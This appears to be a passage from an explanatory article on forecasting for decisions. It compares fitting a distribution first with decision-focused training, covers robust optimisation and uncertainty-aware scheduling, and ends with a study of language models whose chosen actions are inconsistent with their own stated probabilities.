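Decision calibration, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, is a weaker requirement. The forecast has to be right only as far as a given set of decision-makers can tell, so that each one's average cost matches what the forecast led them to expect. If the set includes every possible decision-maker, this is the same as full calibration. If it includes only people who choose among a limited number of actions, a forecaster needs far less data to achieve decision calibration. The newspaper seller, whose two costs are equal, shows why the definition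 includes the expected cost. A windy-day forecast with half the true spread leads this seller to the right order of 100, but gives an expected cost of 12.0 when the true figure is 23.9. That error could lead someone to the wrong decision about whether to open the kiosk at all.

### Fit the distribution first, or train on the decision?

A forecaster with limited records can fit a distribution by likelihood and then choose the best action under it, or can train the model on the loss from the resulting actions. If the model can represent the true distribution, the first method uses the data more efficiently.

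Suppose the forecaster knows that windy-day demand is normal with a standard deviation of 30 and has to learn only the mean. Fitting by likelihood sets the order at the average recorded demand plus 38.4. Training on cost chooses the mean whose order would have cost least on the records, which puts the order at their 90% quantile. Both orders approach 138.4 as records accumulate, but the average makes full use of every record, while the 90% quantile depends mainly on a few busy days. With 50 windy days, the likelihood order typically misses 138.4 by about 4 lunches and the cost-trained order by about 7, giving expected regrets of roughly 0.5 and 1.5 a day.

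Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, study a broad class of smooth nonlinear problems, assuming that the model family contains the true distribution and that data are plentiful. They prove that fitting the distribution first gives the lowest regret, training on cost the second lowest, and scenario averaging over the raw records the highest. Fitting first is also the least likely to exceed any given level of regret. Near the best action, regret is proportional to the square of the parameter error, and maximum likelihood has the smallest such errors in large samples.

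The ranking reverses when the assumed family of distributions is wrong. If the forecaster wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 15, fitting by likelihood still finds the true mean of 100, so the stall makes 119.2 lunches and has a regret of 13.9 a day, however many records it collects. Training on cost moves the fitted mean to 119.2, which is wrong but raises the order to the correct 138.4.

Most real models are slightly wrong, so it matters how wrong a model can be before fitting first loses its advantage. In this example, with 50 windy days, fitting first beats training on cost as long as the assumed standard deviation is within about 15% of the true one. With 5,000 days the margin shrinks to about 1.5%, because the efficiency advantage of fitting first fades as data accumulate, while the error from the wrong assumption does not. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*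 (2025) analyses nearly correct models in general and finds the same kind of trade-off. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that training on cost lowers the two largest terms in the regret when the model is wrong, while fitting first can do better when the model is nearly right.

The 2023 paper's simulations follow this pattern with as few as 10 to 50 records. In one simulation, a shop stocks five products whose demands all have a standard deviation of 1, but the wrong model assumes standard deviations from 5 down to 1. As the researchers moved the assumed values from correct to wrong, the ranking gradually reversed. With the wrong values, more data stopped helping either method that used the model. Training on cost could not correct all five orders, because the model had only one adjustable parameter.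 Scenario averaging did best here, but it is hard to extend to features such as the weather, because a rule free to pick any action for any situation would memorise the records.

The 2023 paper also warns that a correct model may need too many parameters to estimate accurately from a small data set. A simpler, wrong model can then lead to better decisions.

### The same dispute when costs are linear

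When costs are linear, the mean is enough, and the dispute is over how to learn it. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that ordinary regression can learn good decisions much faster than training a model to minimize decision cost.

Their simplest example amounts to a commuter choosing between two routes. The expected difference in travel time is a linear function of the amount of rain with a known slope, so the commuter has to learn only the amount of rain at which to switch. In simulations, the regret of the regression approach fell about as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records, and the regret from training on cost fell as $1/n^{0.67}$. At these rates, a hundred times as much data reduces the first regret to a hundredth of its size and the second only to about 1/22. Training on cost evaluates a switching point only by the cost of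 the routes it selects on the recorded days, so it cannot distinguish two switching points that lie between the same two adjacent recorded amounts of rain.

The size of the advantage depends on how often the best two actions are nearly tied. If the share of situations in which they are within $\delta$ of each other is at most proportional to $\delta^\alpha$, the guaranteed rates are

$$\text{regression: } n^{-(1+\alpha)/2},\qquad \text{training on cost: } n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)},$$

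leaving out logarithmic factors. The two are equal at $\alpha=0$, when near-ties can be arbitrarily common. The commuter has $\alpha=1$, the case in which Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues found that regret grows with the square of the forecast error. These rates require the model family to contain the true mean.

Hu and colleagues also tested wrong models. A driver crosses a five-by-five grid with 40 roads whose average costs depend on five features through a complicated formula. They compared least squares with SPO+, because minimising the decision cost itself was too hard to compute:

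| Model of the road costs | Lower regret | How good the better method was |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formula, unknown coefficients | Least squares | Close to optimal |
| Straight line (wrong) | SPO+ | Sometimes still poor |
| Flexible curve | Least squares | Slightly worse than with the correct formula |

The third row weakens the case for training on decisions, because a forecaster who suspects that a simple model is wrong can switch to a flexible one and keep ordinary training, at least with linear costs and enough data. Hu and colleagues see more reason to train on the decision when the model has to stay simple, for instance so that people can understand how it works. They add that nonlinear costs may also favour it, because fitting the model before choosing the action then requires estimating a whole conditional distribution instead of a mean.

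Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, accept that ordinary regression usually does better than training on decisions when the model is correct, and aim to improve training on decisions for when it is wrong. They point out that the justification for losses such as SPO+ assumes a correct model, so when the model is wrong, more data may not lead to the best decisions it allows. Under mild conditions, their loss is guaranteed to approach those decisions as the data grow.

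To see how it works, let $V(t)$ be the travel time of the fastest route if the forecast times $t$ were certain, and let $y$ be the times recorded that day. Their loss is

$$\frac{V(t)-V(t-hy)}{h}$$

for a small number $h$. As $h$ shrinks, it approaches the actual time on the chosen route. Suppose the main road took 50 minutes and the back road 32, the forecast for the back road was 32, and $h=0.1$:

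| Forecast for the main road | Route chosen | Actual time | Gupta and Huang's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Main | 50 | 50 |
| 32.5 | Back | 32 | 45 |
| 33 | Back | 32 | 40 |
| 34 | Back | 32 | 32 |

The actual time drops from 50 to 32 at a single point, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The new loss falls gradually as the forecast rises from 32 to 33.8. A smaller $h$ makes this slope steeper and narrower but brings the loss closer to the actual time, so $h$ is reduced as records accumulate.

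In Gupta and Huang's test with a wrong model and up to 200 training records, their loss was the only one whose regret, relative to the best decisions the model could produce, fell towards zero. It beat ordinary regression, SPO+ and two other decision-focused losses. However, it is harder to optimise, and no known method does so efficiently in the worst case. The two papers agree on most of the ranking and disagree mainly about which case is typical. Hu and colleagues expect that flexible models will often be good enough, while Gupta and Huang consider the wrong-model case the one worth studying, partly because simple models are easier to interpret and need less data.

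### When data are few or conditions have changed

Neither kind of training shows how reliable the result is. If the shop's owner estimates the cost of an action by averaging over past Saturdays, the true cost will be higher than the estimate about half the time. One remedy is to plan for the worst distribution that is plausible given the records. Operations researchers call this distributionally robust optimisation.

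Suppose 20 of the last 50 Saturdays had a queue, and the assistant now charges 100. Working alone has an estimated cost of 0.4 × 200 = 80, so the owner would work alone. A bound that Simeone uses puts the true distribution within a distance

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{k\log 2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the recorded frequencies with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $k$ is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, 50 Saturdays and $\delta=0.05$, $r$ is 0.21, so the chance of a queue could be as high as 61%. Working alone could then cost 122, and the cautious owner calls the assistant. If the true chance is 40%, this caution wastes 20 every Saturday. After ten years of records with the same frequency, the worst plausible chance is 46%, working alone costs at most 93, and the owner stops paying for caution.

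In return, the owner gets a guarantee that, with 95% probability, the expected cost of the chosen action will be no higher than its worst case over the set. The guarantee holds whenever the set contains the true distribution, because the worst case is then at least as bad as the truth.

More records justify a smaller set only if conditions stay the same. If a cinema opened across the street last month, ten years of Saturday records give a narrow range around a frequency that no longer applies. Simeone handles such changes with the same kind of set, but the decision-maker has to say how large a change is plausible, because the old records do not show this.

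A robust plan can also discard most of the forecast. *Signal-Aware Workload Shifting Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictors* (Johnson, Lechowicz and Hajiesmaili, 2025) studies how to schedule electricity use, such as charging a car, before a deadline when prices or carbon emissions vary by the hour. The forecaster gives an expected price and a range for each hour. The worst case is always that every price is at the top of its range, so the robust plan treats the upper limits as certain.

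Their alternative, UQ-Advice, asks how much the best schedule could change within the ranges. Take a car that needs one hour of charging, with a forecast price of 10 at two o'clock and 20 at five, and ignore the small penalties in their model for uneven schedules:

| Price range at two | Price range at five | Could five o'clock be cheaper? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 17 to 23 | No | 0 |
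| 2 to 14 | 15 to 40 | No | 0 |
| 5 to 25 | 8 to 32 | Yes | 2 |

The score adds up the absolute changes in each hour's share of the charging, so moving all of it from one hour to another counts as 2. The forecast is much less certain in the second row than in the first, but the uncertainty does not affect the decision. UQ-Advice follows the forecast when the score is low, and as the score rises it moves towards a cautious rule that works tolerably whatever the prices turn out to be.

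In simulations on recorded carbon and price data, UQ-Advice improved on other methods by up to 12.6% on average and by up to 26% at the 95th percentile. It did about as well as the forecast-following methods when uncertainty was low, and about as well as the cautious rule when forecasts were poor. The 12.6% and 26% figures are the best results across several settings, and replaying recorded data leaves out the problems of a live system. The result is still consistent with the reasoning above that a decision-maker who knows how unreliable a forecast is can avoid both trusting it blindly and ignoring it.

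### A sound probability and the wrong action

Even a perfect distribution does not help someone who fails to turn it into the right action. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this step in six small language models from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary academic support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support has the lower expected cost when the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The same rule applies to the frost grower, for whom needless protection costs 30 and a missed frost costs 970 more than protecting would have.

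The researchers asked each model for the probability alone five times and averaged the answers. They then gave it the same evidence in a new conversation, together with the costs, and asked for a probability and an action. They repeated this for 200 cases from 20 fields, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them.

When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability they had just stated, compared with half if they had chosen at random. The larger models did hardly any better. The stated probabilities also changed after the models saw the costs, by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation explains, although the costs carry no information about whether the student will drop out.

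Prompting the models to reason step by step cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of them, but the others still went wrong in 15% to 50% of cases. Training each model to keep its own probability and apply the rule helped further. With step-by-step reasoning, the three strongest models then chose wrongly in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar types of description, but the trained models did worse when the costs came in an unfamiliar form. When the researchers replaced a necessary cost with an irrelevant detail, such as how many minutes the support takes, the untrained models rarely detected that the cost was missing. When they answered directly, they correctly identified which costs were present in only 11% to 43% of cases.

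Yamin and colleagues compared each action with the model's own probability, so a more accurate probability would not have prevented these mistakes. Their results cover small models and choices between two actions, and they cite evaluations in which the strongest models were fairly but not perfectly consistent. When the costs are available as numbers, a simpler remedy than training is to ask the model for the probability before it sees the costs and have an ordinary program apply the threshold.
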